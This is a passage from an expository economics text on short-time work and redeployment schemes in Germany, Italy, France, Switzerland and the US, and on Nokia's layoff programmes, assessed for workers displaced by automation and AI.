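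A bank's affiliates would probably have surplus clerks of their own, as in the 1990s. The public subsidy would do little about a lasting loss of work, and revenue from the levy that funds it would fall as payrolls shrank. A profitable bank could still afford to support its staff for years, but whether it would is less certain, since recent early-retirement rounds suggest that profitable companies have become less willing to keep workers in their fifties.

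Japan now has one advantage it lacked in the 1990s, because its population is shrinking and hospitals and care homes are short of staff. But the government sets prices for much of their work, which holds down wages, as Etsuro Shioji argues in the Japan Labor Review. A displaced bank clerk could probably find a job there, but somebody would have to make up the difference from the clerk's old pay, perhaps for the rest of the clerk's career.

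## Short-time work in Germany

Germany's short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, was the first of its kind and is older than Japan's employment adjustment subsidy. It became a model for other governments after 2009, when German output fell sharply but unemployment hardly rose. German law allows it only for temporary losses of work, so it offers little to workers whose jobs AI has permanently eliminated. But German governments have repeatedly extended its time limit, most recently while manufacturers were losing business that may never return. One extension was sudden enough for economists to measure the effect of the extra months.

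### How Kurzarbeit works

To claim short-time work benefit, a German firm must notify the public employment agency, which applies four tests. The loss of work must have economic causes or result from an unavoidable event, and it must be temporary. The firm must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, so it first has to use up alternatives such as the overtime that workers have saved in working-time accounts. In any month for which the firm claims, at least a third of the staff must also lose more than 10 percent of their gross pay. If the firm has a works council, the elected body that represents staff in German workplaces, it needs the council's consent to shorter hours before it notifies the agency. The German parliament's research service explains these rules in *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung* (2026).

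Once the agency has approved a firm, managers decide each month how many hours each person will work. The firm pays wages for those hours plus the short-time benefit. It then sends the agency a list of workers and amounts, and the agency reimburses the benefit. The benefit is 60 percent of the net pay a worker has lost, or 67 percent for a worker with a child.

Suppose a worker earns 3,600 euros a month before tax and takes home 2,400. If her hours are halved, she earns 1,800 and might take home 1,400, because she pays a smaller share of it in tax. She has lost 1,000 euros of net pay, so the benefit is 600 euros, or 670 if she has a child. She ends up with at least 2,000 euros, five-sixths of her normal take-home pay.

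Her employer must still pay social security contributions for the hours she doesn't work. These are about 41 percent of 80 percent of her lost pay, according to *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025). If she works half her usual hours, that comes to 0.41 × 0.8 × 1,800, or about 590 euros a month. If she had no work at all, it would be about 1,180 euros. In the earlier calculation, dismissing and later replacing a worker costs 20,000 euros, so it would be worth keeping her on with no work for almost 17 months if the work were certain to return, and for about eight and a half months if the chance were even.

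In 2009 and 2020 the government paid some or all of these contributions. If it pays all of them, keeping an idle worker costs the employer almost nothing, so the employer has little reason to stop using short-time work even if the lost work will never return. The arrangement then ends only when the legal conditions are no longer met or the time limit runs out.

That limit is normally twelve months and applies to the whole establishment. After three months without benefits, a firm that still meets the conditions can start again. In exceptional labor market conditions, the government can raise the limit to 24 months by ordinance, without a new law. In 2008 and 2009 it rose from six months, then the legal limit, to 18 and then 24, and during the pandemic it reached 28. In recessions, American governments usually extend unemployment benefits, while German governments mostly leave those alone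 and extend short-time work.

Unemployment insurance pays for short-time work. Workers and employers each contribute 1.3 percent of pay, up to a ceiling. Contributions are not experience-rated, so a firm that uses short-time work every few years pays the same rate as one that never does. Critics cited by the parliament's research service argue that the scheme therefore subsidizes industries that use it heavily. Defenders reply that it can save the insurance fund money if the fund would otherwise have to pay unemployment benefits. Whether it does depends on how many of the workers would have lost their jobs, which is very hard to measure.

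### A job that will not come back

An insurer that automates its claims department would fail the legal tests because the loss of work is permanent and results from its own decision. A translation agency whose customers switch to AI would probably fail too, even though it made no such decision. According to *Short-time work in times of geopolitical crisis*, on the German law firm blog Kliemt.blog, technological displacement and lasting falls in demand are ordinary business risks, which do not by themselves justify short-time work.

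This rule is hard to apply because nobody can be sure at the time whether lost work will return. The translation agency's managers might sincerely blame a weak economy. Payments are provisional until the employment agency examines the whole case at the end, which discourages false claims. Firms that wanted to continue beyond twelve months in 2025 had to explain why the loss of work was still temporary, according to the local news site Regensburger Nachrichten. Even so, establishments that began short-time work between 2009 and 2021 had already lost an average of 2.8 percent of their staff in the previous year, while others had grown by 1.2 percent, Brinkmann and colleagues report.

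Short-time work can still provide extra months of income to a worker whose job will disappear anyway. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) cites an example that critics use against the scheme. One worker loses her job and is unemployed for 15 months, 12 of them covered by unemployment insurance. Another works half hours for six months with the short-time benefit, is then dismissed, and can still draw unemployment benefits for 12 months. The second worker has lost no more income but receives more from the insurance fund. She has also had six months to look for work while employed. But the fund has paid to delay an unemployment claim that it must still pay in full.

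### Two temporary shocks

In 2009 German output fell by about 5 percent, but the unemployment rate rose by less than half a percentage point. An average of about 1.1 million people were on short-time work that year, many of them in manufacturing, where export orders had collapsed and later recovered. The scheme cost between 4 and 5 billion euros that year, including the contributions the government refunded.

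The pandemic scheme was several times larger. At its peak, about a third of all employees worked in establishments that used short-time work, and about a sixth were on it themselves. Brinkmann and colleagues count 402,008 establishments that used it in 2020 and 2021, compared with 30,415 in the previous seven years. They put the cost in 2020 at 22.1 billion euros.

Easier rules explain part of the increase. A firm now qualified if a tenth of its staff lost pay, instead of a third. Workers who had lost at least half their pay received 70 percent of the lost amount from the fourth month and 80 percent from the seventh, or 77 and 87 percent with children. A worker without children who normally took home 2,400 euros a month and had no work would have received 1,440 euros at first, 1,680 from the fourth month and 1,920 from the seventh.

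Short-time work also supported different people in 2020 and 2021 than in 2009 and 2010. In the earlier period, establishments using it had an average of 63 employees, against 32 at other establishments. In the later period, they were about the same size as the others and paid less, an average of 90 euros a day against 108. Within an establishment, the workers on short hours tended to have less education and simpler tasks.

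Economists at the Federal Employment Agency's Institute for Employment Research credit the scheme with preventing a steep rise in unemployment in both crises. The institute's *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* (Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter, 2026) stresses that the pandemic was temporary. Much of the longest support went to service industries such as hotels and restaurants, whose customers returned when the restrictions ended. The workers' skills were still useful, and their employers didn't have to find and train new staff.

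The evidence for individual workers is less favorable. Brinkmann and colleagues matched records of who was on short-time work in 2020 and 2021 with employment histories. Workers on the scheme were more likely to stay with their employer than similar workers who were not, but only because fewer of them moved to other employers. They were no less likely to become unemployed. This comparison can't show how the workers would have done if the scheme had not existed, when far more firms might have laid people off at the same time. The people firms put on short hours were also mostly those less likely to stay, for reasons that the records may only partly capture. Studies in France, Switzerland and Italy that compared firms with and without access to such schemes, however, found that short-time work saved jobs, at least at first.

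### The extra six months in 2012

An abrupt policy change in 2012 provided good evidence on how long short-time work should last. The limit on how long firms could use the scheme had gone back to six months at the start of the year. Germany's labor minister, Ursula von der Leyen, publicly rejected an extension as late as 25 November. On 7 December she announced that the limit would double to twelve months, even for firms already on the scheme.

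This split the firms by date. One that had started in May had used up its six months in October and got nothing more. One that had started in July was still receiving benefits in December and could continue for another six months. Neither could have planned for this. Brinkmann and colleagues compared firms on either side of June, leaving out those that started in June itself because their eligibility depended on the exact day. In simplified form, they estimated

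$$y_i = \alpha + \beta_1 D_i + \beta_2 D_i T_i + \tau T_i .$$

Here $y_i$ is an outcome for firm $i$, such as the share of its original workers who have a job a year later. $D_i$ is the number of months between June 2012 and the month the firm started short-time work, and $T_i$ is 1 for firms that started after June and 0 for the others. The terms with $D_i$ allow for a gradual trend on each side of the cutoff, and $\tau$ measures the jump at the cutoff, which is the effect of the extra six months. The full version also uses firms that started in 2011 to remove seasonal patterns, and it removes differences between industries and regions.

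The extension didn't measurably reduce non-employment. A year after the start of short-time work, the estimated difference was 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point. This rules out a large effect but not one of about a point. Workers at firms with the longer limit were 2.8 points more likely to be with the same employer, but the standard error was 3 points, so this could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it reflects fewer moves to other firms, since overall employment was about the same.

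However, wages grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more over four years at firms that received the extension. That is a large gap, since average wage growth at firms that started short-time work in 2012 was only about 11 percent over four years. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that firms without the extension kept their workers by agreeing on smaller pay rises with them. Workers who left in the first two years didn't share this loss. The public money mostly raised the pay of people who would have kept their jobs without it.

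Brinkmann and colleagues found support for this explanation when they compared firms grouped by industry, region and size. In groups where wages fell behind by an extra 10 percent, firms kept about 8.6 percent more of their staff. The gap in pay was also larger where local unemployment was high, probably because workers with fewer alternatives accept lower pay to keep a job. In their simulation, a longer limit preserves only about 1 percent of jobs if every firm can renegotiate pay after a bad shock, but almost 10 percent if one firm in twenty can't.

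Later evidence from firms leaving short-time work agrees with the 2012 result. About 6 percent of firms used the scheme for the maximum time between 2009 and 2018, according to Fitzenberger and colleagues. Firms that stopped earlier recovered their staff losses within a year, while those that ran out of benefits continued to shrink. Most of the workers who left these shrinking firms went straight to another employer. Even in the regions with the most unemployment, workers were no more likely to become unemployed when the benefits ended. This comparison alone can't show the effect of the time limit, because firms that use up their benefits are usually in worse shape.

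Two features of that episode limit how far the result applies. First, the euro crisis didn't turn into a deep recession in Germany, and a long hiring boom soon followed. A firm that accepted lower profits for a few months in 2012 was therefore usually right to wait, and workers who wanted to leave could find other jobs. Fitzenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the slump of the mid-2020s is more serious. Second, German firms can often negotiate pay with their own staff. This is much less common in Italy, where governments also faced a far longer recession.

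Lower pay is also less useful against automation than against a slump. A worker may keep her job by taking a 6 percent pay cut for a few years if customers will return. But if software does the same work for a twentieth of her wage, she could not live on pay low enough to compete.

### The dispute over 24 months

The question came up again when German manufacturing went into a long decline. From January 2025 the government doubled the limit on short-time work from 12 to 24 months, at first for one year. In November 2025 the leaders of the governing parties, meeting as the Koalitionsausschuss (2025), agreed to keep the 24-month limit until the end of 2026 to help struggling firms and protect jobs.

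The ministry argued in its draft that without the extension, experienced workers would become unemployed, and firms would have to recruit and train new ones when work returned. It also suggested that firms could use the idle hours for training. In its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), the Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) called the decision understandable, since it would let firms and workers plan during a weak economy with geopolitical risks. The agency expected the extension to cost an extra 100 to 180 million euros. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of short-time work in 2020, but the agency was already running a deficit and would need more help from the federal budget.

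Fitzenberger and colleagues accept that the economy was weak but think the main question was whether the work would return, which the draft took for granted. Output had been falling for years in the car, chemical, machinery and metal industries. Energy was expensive, Chinese competitors had caught up, and American tariffs had hurt exports. The institute's forecasts implied that industry would lose 132,000 jobs in 2025 and 74,000 more in 2026. Under those conditions, they argue, a longer limit on short-time work keeps people in firms that may not survive and slows their move to employers that are short of skilled staff.

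Stefanie Wolter worked on both this statement and the study of the 2012 extension, so the two aren't independent support for the same view. The argument is also stronger for the economy as a whole than for individual workers. Industrial jobs in Germany pay well, and in the German records discussed earlier, much of the lasting loss after a layoff came from moving to an employer that paid less. A machinist in his fifties might reasonably prefer another year on short hours to an immediate move. Workers who moved after 2012 avoided a pay penalty, but the labor market was growing at the time.

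The main employers' federation, the BDA, shared some of the institute's doubts. It said that short-time work suits temporary downturns but can't make up for missing economic reforms, and that the insurance fund's reserves had been used up long before (BDA, 2025). The trade union federation DGB welcomed the extension because it would help firms keep skilled workers.

The ordinance of 17 December 2025, *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), allows firms to claim short-time work benefits for up to 24 months, but only until 31 December 2026. The twelve-month limit applies again from 1 January 2027, according to the federal employment agency's staff instructions, *Befristete Verlängerung der Bezugsdauer von Kurzarbeitergeld* (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2025). A firm that has used 18 months by then will lose its benefits immediately, while one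 that has used eight can claim for four more. The government adopted the latest extension only two weeks before the previous one expired, so a late change is possible.

Fitzenberger and colleagues suggest making long use of short-time work less attractive. After about six months, the agency could require training or make firms pay a larger share of the cost. Firms that used the scheme heavily could also repay some of the money, or contribute at a higher rate, in better years. This experience rating would work best for firms that recover, since those that don't might close before repaying anything. Fitzenberger and colleagues also point to Spain, which gave workers on short hours incentives to change employers during the pandemic, though nobody has yet reliably measured the effects.

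### Why few people train during idle hours

Short-time work leaves workers with free time for training while they still receive an income, but surveys in the summer and autumn of 2020 found that only 5 percent of the workers on short-time work, and 10 percent of the firms, used the time for training. In December 2020, parliament offered to refund half the employer's social security contributions for workers on approved courses, and some of the course fees until July 2023. Few firms accepted the offer between early 2022 and mid-2024, according to Fitzenberger and colleagues.

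Part of the reason may be the legal condition that makes the scheme affordable. To receive the benefit, a firm has to argue that the old work will soon return. Managers who believe this have little reason to train a machinist as an electrician, and they will want him available as soon as orders pick up. They also set hours month by month, which makes it hard to schedule a long course. Firms that expect the work to disappear have the most reason to retrain their staff, but they aren't supposed to be in the scheme.

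### Transfer companies

German law has a separate benefit for permanent losses of work, called transfer short-time work benefit (*Transferkurzarbeitergeld*). It aims to keep people employed, but not to save their jobs at the firm. Before the employer and the works council agree on the terms of a restructuring, they must get advice from the employment agency. The employer then puts the workers in a separate unit, usually an outside transfer company that employs them for a fixed period and helps them find new jobs.

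The workers receive 60 or 67 percent of their lost net pay, as in ordinary short-time work. The employer has to suggest vacancies and offer suitable training to those who lack the skills for a new job. The benefit lasts at most twelve months and cannot be extended, even in a recession or when vacancies are scarce. Workers who still have no job can then claim unemployment benefits.

The insurance fund pays the benefit and may contribute to the cost of training. The old employer pays the social security contributions, the workers' holidays and the costs of running the transfer company, and most employers also top up the benefit. For a worker who normally earns 3,600 euros a month and takes home 2,400, the benefit is 1,440. If the employer raises it to 80 percent of normal net pay, the top-up costs 480 a month and the contributions about 1,180. Over twelve months the employer would pay almost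 20,000 euros before holidays and administration, and the fund would pay 17,280 in benefits.

This arrangement suits a healthy company closing one factory better than a failing company that needs cash. It would also suit a profitable bank that has automated its back office. The clerks would have an income and help with applications for up to a year while they looked for work, and the employer wouldn't have to pretend their jobs would return. But a transfer company doesn't create vacancies, so, like secondment, it would help much less if other banks were cutting clerks too.

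### Paying people to retrain before they lose their jobs

IG Metall, Germany's largest industrial union, proposed a benefit between these two in *That's why we need the Transformation Short-Time Work Allowance* (2019). The union described a firm that was switching to new products, as Volkswagen was then doing with electric cars. Production would fall for a time, and many workers would need different skills when it recovered. The unemployment insurance fund would support them on short hours while they trained, and managers and the works council would jointly choose the courses. Workers would stay with their employer instead of moving to a transfer company.

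The proposal assumes that the employer will have enough work for the workers afterwards. That is plausible when a car maker changes from diesel engines to electric motors, although even Volkswagen planned to cut thousands of jobs. It is less plausible when a company introduces software to do the same work with fewer people.

In April 2024 Germany introduced a similar allowance for training, *Qualifizierungsgeld*. It pays workers 60 or 67 percent of the net pay they lose while they train, and the employer pays for the course. The firm must show that structural change has created a need for new skills in at least a fifth of its workforce, or a tenth if it has fewer than 250 employees, but it needn't show any loss of work. It also needs an agreement with the works council or the union, and the training must last more than 120 hours.

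This scheme is the closest of the German schemes to the redeployment that workers displaced by AI would need, because a firm can use it while the old job still exists. But the threshold could exclude many of them. If a bank with 1,000 employees automates the work of 150 clerks and wants to retrain them as advisers, only 15 percent of its staff need new skills, so it doesn't qualify. A bank with 200 employees that retrained 30 clerks would qualify, even though that is also 15 percent. A firm would also have to know which jobs it will have in a year or two, and few firms can predict that when the software is changing quickly.

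*Beschäftigte sollen leichter neue Jobs erproben können* (dpa-AFX, July 2026) reports plans for a "job-to-job trial", in which workers could try out a position at another firm without first resigning from their own. Like Japanese secondment, the trial would let workers move without a break in employment, and it would reduce the risk for those nervous about leaving a secure job. In September, the Greens in parliament asked for a broader "work insurance" to support people through ecological and digital change (Deutscher Bundestag, *Grüne fordern Arbeitsversicherung*, 2026).

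## Short-time work in Italy's long recession

German law limits ordinary short-time work to temporary losses of work, but Italy's scheme, the *Cassa Integrazione Guadagni*, also covers firms in deep crisis or reorganization, whose old jobs may never come back. Italian firms used it heavily in the recession that began with the 2008 financial crisis and returned with the European debt crisis a few years later. Their experience shows what a public fund can do for workers when the loss of work lasts longer than the support.

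### A cheap scheme for firms in trouble

The Cassa dates from 1941 and has several branches. The ordinary branch covers short interruptions, such as bad weather or a dip in orders. The extraordinary branch covers company crises and restructuring, and it became more important as the recession went on.

Until 2015 the extraordinary branch replaced about 80 percent of the pay that workers lost, up to a monthly cap (1,065 euros in 2009). A firm could claim for up to 12 months in a crisis and 24 months in a reorganization, and most claimed for almost exactly a year. Workers did not have to train or look for another job, and the firm could still dismiss them. Managers had to show economic need and submit a recovery plan, but the authorities approved 99.99 percent of applications, according to Landais and Giupponi.

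Payroll contributions from eligible firms and their workers financed most of the cost. A firm that used the scheme also paid a fee of 3 percent of the subsidy if it had up to 50 employees and 4.5 percent if it had more. If a worker who earned 1,200 euros a month had no work at all, she would receive 960 euros, and a larger employer would pay a fee of 43 euros. Under the German rules described earlier, the employer would owe about 390 euros in social security contributions.

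The fee was so low that employers had a reason to keep people whose work was almost certainly gone. In the earlier example, a worker earns 4,000 a month and costs 20,000 to dismiss and later replace. Her subsidy would reach the cap, so the fee would be about 48 euros a month, or 575 a year. If the employer had no other costs, a year on the scheme would be cheaper than dismissal if the work had at least a 3 percent chance of returning (575 / 20,000). By 2013 almost 5 percent of the Italian workforce was on short-time work, at a cost of about 0.5 percent of the country's output.

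### Comparing firms on either side of the rules

Firms that apply for help are usually in worse shape than firms that don't, so comparing the two directly would make any scheme look bad. Landais and Giupponi made a better comparison using Italy's eligibility rules, which date from the 1970s. To use the extraordinary branch, most firms needed more than 15 full-time-equivalent employees and a certain kind of social security code. Firms in the same narrow industry could have different codes. Among companies that installed electrical machinery, for example, only those with one particular code qualified.

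Landais and Giupponi studied firms with 5 to 25 employees, using a double comparison like the one in the study of telephone operators. Among firms with eligible codes, they compared the change since 2007 at those above the size limit with the change at those below it. They then subtracted the same difference among firms with ineligible codes.

The subtraction matters because Italian firms with more than 15 employees also faced stricter dismissal rules, which might have affected their staffing in a recession even without the scheme.

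Eligibility raised the share of firms using the scheme by only about 5 percentage points, so the economists had to scale up the average difference in headcount. If headcount at eligible firms was about 2 percent higher on average, and 5 percent of those firms accounted for the whole gap, their headcount must have been about 40 percent higher.

The full calculation showed that firms on the scheme cut hours per employee by 40 percent and had about 45 percent more employees than they would have had without it. Firms in general lost staff after 2009, but those on the scheme lost far fewer. Output per worker fell roughly in line with hours, which suggests that firms weren't just reporting shorter hours to collect the subsidy.

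Only permanent employees benefited. Firms on the scheme had about 54 percent more permanent staff and about 31 percent fewer fixed-term staff than they would have had without it. Firms could let fixed-term contracts expire, whereas dismissing permanent workers was expensive. As on the American docks and in Japanese steelworks, the workers with the weakest claim to a job bore more of the adjustment.

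### Which firms used it

The subsidy was well targeted in one respect. Among eligible firms, those that looked most likely to make mass layoffs were 80 percent more likely to use the scheme. Many firms with little cash were also more likely to use it. Among firms with less cash than the median, the scheme raised the probability of surviving into the next year by about 17 percent. It had no clear effect on the survival of the others. A firm without savings may have to dismiss people it expects to need again because, unlike a firm with savings, it can't pay idle staff for a few months.

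But the scheme also attracted firms that had been weak before the recession. The least productive quarter of firms were almost four times as likely to use it as the most productive quarter, perhaps partly because its extraordinary branch was meant for severe crises. The least productive firms also cut hours the most and saved the fewest jobs. At the most productive firms, each 1 percent cut in hours per worker went with about 4 percent more employees, though the estimate is imprecise. At the least productive firms, the same cut went with almost no increase in employees, and the subsidy did not make those firms more likely to survive.

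### After the subsidy ended

The effects on hours and headcount disappeared as soon as firms left the scheme. To see what happened to the workers, Landais and Giupponi matched each one with two similar workers, one at an ineligible firm and one laid off by an ineligible firm.

Workers' total income from pay and benefits fell by 18 percent in the year they entered the scheme, which left it about 18 points higher than that of the laid-off group. Two years later it was 30 to 35 percent below its starting level and only slightly higher than the income of those laid off at the outset. After three years, workers from low-productivity firms had no advantage over comparable laid-off workers in employment or income, while those from high-productivity firms were still clearly ahead.

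These comparisons are weaker evidence than those based on eligibility, because firms chose whether and when to apply. A firm that used the scheme may have been in deeper trouble than the matched worker's employer. Landais and Giupponi therefore also compared permanent and fixed-term staff within the same firms, where managers put a far larger share of permanent staff on the scheme. The permanent staff were more likely to stay employed at first, but that advantage also disappeared once the scheme ended.

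The scheme was therefore worth roughly a fifth of a year's income to a typical worker. That is useful to a household with a mortgage, but small compared with the one or two years' earnings that American men lost after mass layoffs.

The better results at productive firms may not apply to workers displaced by automation. The study measured firms' productivity before the recession, not the prospects of particular jobs. An insurer that has automated its claims department may be highly productive and still have no work for its claims clerks to return to.

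### Firms that could not hire

To measure how much the scheme held back growing firms, Landais and Giupponi compared about 600 local labor markets. The areas differed in how many people had worked at eligible firms before the recession, which strongly predicted how much of the workforce later went on the scheme.

Employment at ineligible firms was about 0.94 percent lower in areas where the share of workers on the scheme was 1 percentage point higher, mainly because those firms hired fewer people. Productivity growth was also about 2 percent lower. Areas with more eligible workers had not been growing more slowly before the recession, so the difference was probably not just a continuation of an older trend.

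The evidence that the scheme reduced employment at ineligible firms is much firmer than the evidence on how many jobs they lost. Landais and Giupponi calculate that these firms lost only 0.03 jobs for each job the scheme saved, which looks low beside their other estimates. Suppose ineligible firms employed a quarter of an area's workers. They would then lose about 0.24 jobs for each additional worker on the scheme. A 45 percent rise in headcount implies that the scheme saved about 0.3 jobs for each worker on it, so losses at ineligible firms would offset most of the gain.

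Landais and Giupponi also built a model of the Italian labor market, with productive and unproductive firms, and adjusted it to match their findings. In the model, unemployment during the recession would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without the scheme, but productivity across the economy would have been about 2 percent higher. The scheme reduced employment at productive firms by about 10 percent and raised it at unproductive ones by almost half.

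Giupponi and Landais (2019), in *Subsidising labour hoarding in recessions*, still judged the scheme worth having. Workers valued the income, and because jobs were so scarce, each person who stayed employed meant one fewer competing with the unemployed for work. Firms with access to the subsidy cut hours more than they needed to, which raised its cost, but the government saved money because fewer people claimed unemployment benefits. On balance, each euro paid to a worker cost the government about 1.38 euros. Estimates for unemployment insurance, which reduces the incentive to look for work, range from 1.50 to 2.50 dollars for each extra dollar paid.

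### Jobs saved in France and Switzerland

French and Swiss studies of the same period found more lasting benefits. In France, local government offices decided which firms could use short-time work, and some approved more applications than others. *The heterogeneous impact of short-time work* (Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, 2021) used those differences to compare firms that faced similar falls in demand but had different access to the scheme.

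The economists divided firms into five equal groups by how much their working hours were likely to fall in 2009. In the hardest-hit group, each additional worker on short-time work saved 0.6 jobs. Total hours at these firms rose, because the workers they kept added more hours than the scheme cut. Firms in this group that had used the scheme also grew faster until 2011. In the other four groups, the scheme reduced hours without saving a detectable number of jobs.

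Much of the French money went to employers who would have kept their staff anyway. At the hardest-hit firms, each job saved cost about 2,700 euros, or 7 percent of the annual cost of employing a worker. Counting the subsidies to all other firms, the figure was roughly 17,000 euros, or 45 percent. Cahuc and colleagues suggest subsidizing only large cuts in hours, because a worker who loses a few hours a week is rarely at risk of dismissal. They also recommend experience rating, which charges firms more the more they use the scheme, so that firms don't come to rely on it for every seasonal or recurring dip.

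In Switzerland, regional governments called cantons decide on applications for short-time work, and their standards vary partly by chance. The economists Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler compared successful applicants with similar establishments that the cantons had turned down. They found that the use of short-time work in 2009 had prevented about 20,600 dismissals by 2012, rather than just postponing them, and that more than a third of those workers would otherwise have become long-term unemployed.

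Swissinfo reports that the Swiss scheme cost about 1.1 billion francs in 2009, or around 53,000 francs for each dismissal it prevented. Long-term unemployment is also expensive, and Kopp and Siegenthaler estimate that the savings on unemployment benefits may have covered the scheme's whole cost.

### Why the Italian gains did not last

The French and Swiss gains lasted because business recovered while the workers were still employed. In Italy, the subsidy usually ran out after a year, but demand stayed weak for several more years.

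German evidence also suggests that the length of the recession mattered. Giupponi and colleagues report that three years after entering short-time work in the same crisis, German workers' earnings had fully recovered, while Italian workers' earnings were still about 30 percent down. The German figures cover only the Nuremberg area, so they may not represent the whole country. Within Italy, the scheme seemed to save more jobs in the industries and areas that recovered from 2010 onward, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

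Italian managers couldn't have known this in advance. Firms surveyed by the Bank of Italy expected the first shock to pass. Many of the same firms would probably have qualified in 2009 even under a stricter test, like Germany's, of whether the work would return. Such a test might have helped more in 2012, when the recession had lasted long enough for managers and officials to see which firms were not recovering.

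Firms' cash and wage flexibility help explain why short-time work saved jobs in some places and not in others. A subsidy can save a job only if the firm would otherwise eliminate it. Many French firms with small losses could afford to keep their staff through the slump anyway, so the subsidy didn't change what they did. Without a subsidy, Italian firms with little cash couldn't afford to keep even workers they would soon need.

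Italian firms also had little freedom to cut pay. National agreements set minimum wages for each occupation in an industry and cover nearly all private-sector employees. A deal at a single firm can only improve on them. Among workers who stayed with the same employer and had no access to the scheme, hourly pay almost never fell from one year to the next, and nearly all kept the same contractual hours.

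In Germany, by contrast, Brinkmann and colleagues found that firms that didn't receive the 2012 extension kept their staff by holding down wages. IZA World of Labor's *Short-time work compensation schemes and employment* similarly concludes that, in general, these schemes work well where regulations make it hard to adjust hours and wages at a single plant. But flexible pay would not have made up for lost customers in a recession as long as Italy's.

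### Work sharing in the United States

American states have short-time work programs, usually called work sharing, but employers rarely use them. Congress promoted them in 2012 and again in 2020, and about half the states had one when the pandemic began. In April 2020 more than 16 percent of working-age people in Germany, France, Italy and Britain were on short-time work or a similar scheme. Almost none were in the United States, where the share on unemployment benefits jumped from about 2 percent to 12 percent.

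The rules may explain part of this gap. State programs generally require employers to cut the working week by 10 to 60 percent, so a restaurant that had to close completely couldn't use them. American employers also had the familiar option of laying workers off temporarily and recalling them later. In the meantime, the workers drew unemployment benefits, which Congress raised by $600 a week from March to July 2020. But a plan to recall workers isn't enforceable, and some of these layoffs inevitably become permanent.

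The European approach kept far more people in their jobs during the first months of the pandemic. Transatlantic differences in unemployment and hours then narrowed in the medium term, according to the European Union's *Job retention schemes in perspective*. This narrowing is consistent with much of the work coming back, whether workers waited for it at their old firm or on unemployment benefits. When the work doesn't come back, benefits paid directly to the unemployed have the advantage of not depending on the old employer's survival. Giupponi and colleagues recommend both short-time work and unemployment insurance.

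### What Italy has changed since

Italian governments have since tried to make the extraordinary branch harder to use as a substitute for closure. A 2012 law excluded bankrupt firms from 2016 onward. A decree that took effect in September 2015 extended the scheme to some apprentices and changed the fee. According to the Italian Parliament's summary, the fee no longer depended on firm size and instead rose with use, which is a form of experience rating. Barbieri (2015), in *Cassa integrazione*, reported that the top rate for the extraordinary branch had been 4.5 percent and that the new starting rate was 9 percent.

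The decree also applied the rate to the wages that workers would have earned in the missing hours, instead of to the subsidy, so the fee for highly paid staff much more than doubled. For the idle worker on 4,000 euros a month, it would rise from 48 to 360 euros a month, or 4,320 a year. A year on the scheme would then be cheaper than dismissal only if the work had at least a 22 percent chance of returning, compared with 3 percent before. Giupponi and colleagues report that use of short-time work has tended to fall when governments tightened experience rating. A higher fee may also deter the firms shortest of cash, which benefited most from the scheme in the recession.

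Later reforms added training, individual help finding a job and a wage subsidy to encourage other employers to hire the workers. These address the main gap in the old scheme, under which people could spend a year on short hours without any help preparing for another job. Nobody had evaluated the new measures when the European Union published its review, so it isn't known whether workers now do better after the payments end.

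The closest evidence comes from German transfer companies. Workers who entered them tended to have poor prospects, and the program raised their chance of having a new job within five years by about 5 percentage points, mainly through training and job search help. That is a modest gain for a year of support, but more than the old Italian scheme achieved for workers at weak firms.

Slovenia has been planning a permanent scheme that would link support for workers on short hours to training, particularly for those affected by digitalization and automation. Such a scheme would use workers' idle time better than Italy did during the recession.

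## Help in finding a new employer at Nokia and in Sweden

An employer that will never need its workers again can help them find work elsewhere. Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, paid for this itself when its phone business collapsed. In Sweden, employers pay into shared funds that help laid-off workers from any member firm, so workers can get help even if their employer goes bankrupt.

### The closed plant in Bochum

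In January 2008 Nokia announced that it would close its phone factory in Bochum, in western Germany, and move production to Romania, where labor was cheaper. The 2,300 employees had no warning, and tens of thousands of people traveled to Bochum to protest, according to the German broadcaster DW. Nine days after the announcement, Nokia reported a record profit of 7.2 billion euros. Hüsson (2008), writing for the union federation IndustriALL, adds that Nokia had been required to guarantee the plant's jobs in return for state subsidies, but only until 31 December 2007, two weeks before the announcement.

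Germans called for a boycott of Nokia phones, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia demanded that the company repay 41 million euros in subsidies, DW reported. In July Nokia agreed to repay 1.3 million plus interest, according to DW's *Phone Row* (2008). In April it had already agreed with the works council on a package of 200 million euros for the workers, almost three times what it had first planned, according to Mind's *Nokia to pay €200 million for the closing of its Bochum factory* (2008). The package came to about 87,000 euros per employee and covered severance and a transfer company like those described earlier. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, reports that Nokia also saved around 300 jobs by selling parts of the site. The plant's 757 agency workers had lost their jobs first, according to IndustriALL's *Nokia*.

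### The Bridge program

Nokia soon had to cut far more jobs in Finland. It sold half the world's mobile phones in 2007, but Apple's iPhone and phones running Google's Android reduced its share to less than 20 percent within three years. It employed about 23,000 people in Finland at its peak and about 5,000 by 2013.

The board wanted to avoid another Bochum, and in early 2011 it approved a program called Bridge. Its head, Matti Vanska, says in the BBC's *The upside to being let go by Nokia* that the company wanted to do more than the legal minimum. Workers at the affected sites could choose one of five kinds of help. They could apply for other jobs at Nokia, look for work elsewhere with help from coaches and job fairs, start a business, train for a new occupation, or propose a plan of their own, such as a job with a charity.

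People who started a business could receive 10,000 to 25,000 euros each, and up to four could pool their grants in one firm. They had to present a business plan and work full-time in the firm for at least a year, but Nokia took no stake. Separately, Nokia gave severance of 6 to 18 months' pay to workers who agreed to leave before the layoff negotiations ended, as it had done before Bridge. For someone on the displaced workers' average income of 53,000 euros a year, this came to between 26,500 and 79,500 euros.

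The company also benefited, because it needed many of these workers for months after telling them their site would close or shrink. Future Skills Centre's *Nokia's bridge program*, a summary of a Harvard case study, reports that a third of Nokia's phone sales in 2011–12 came from new products those sites had developed and made.

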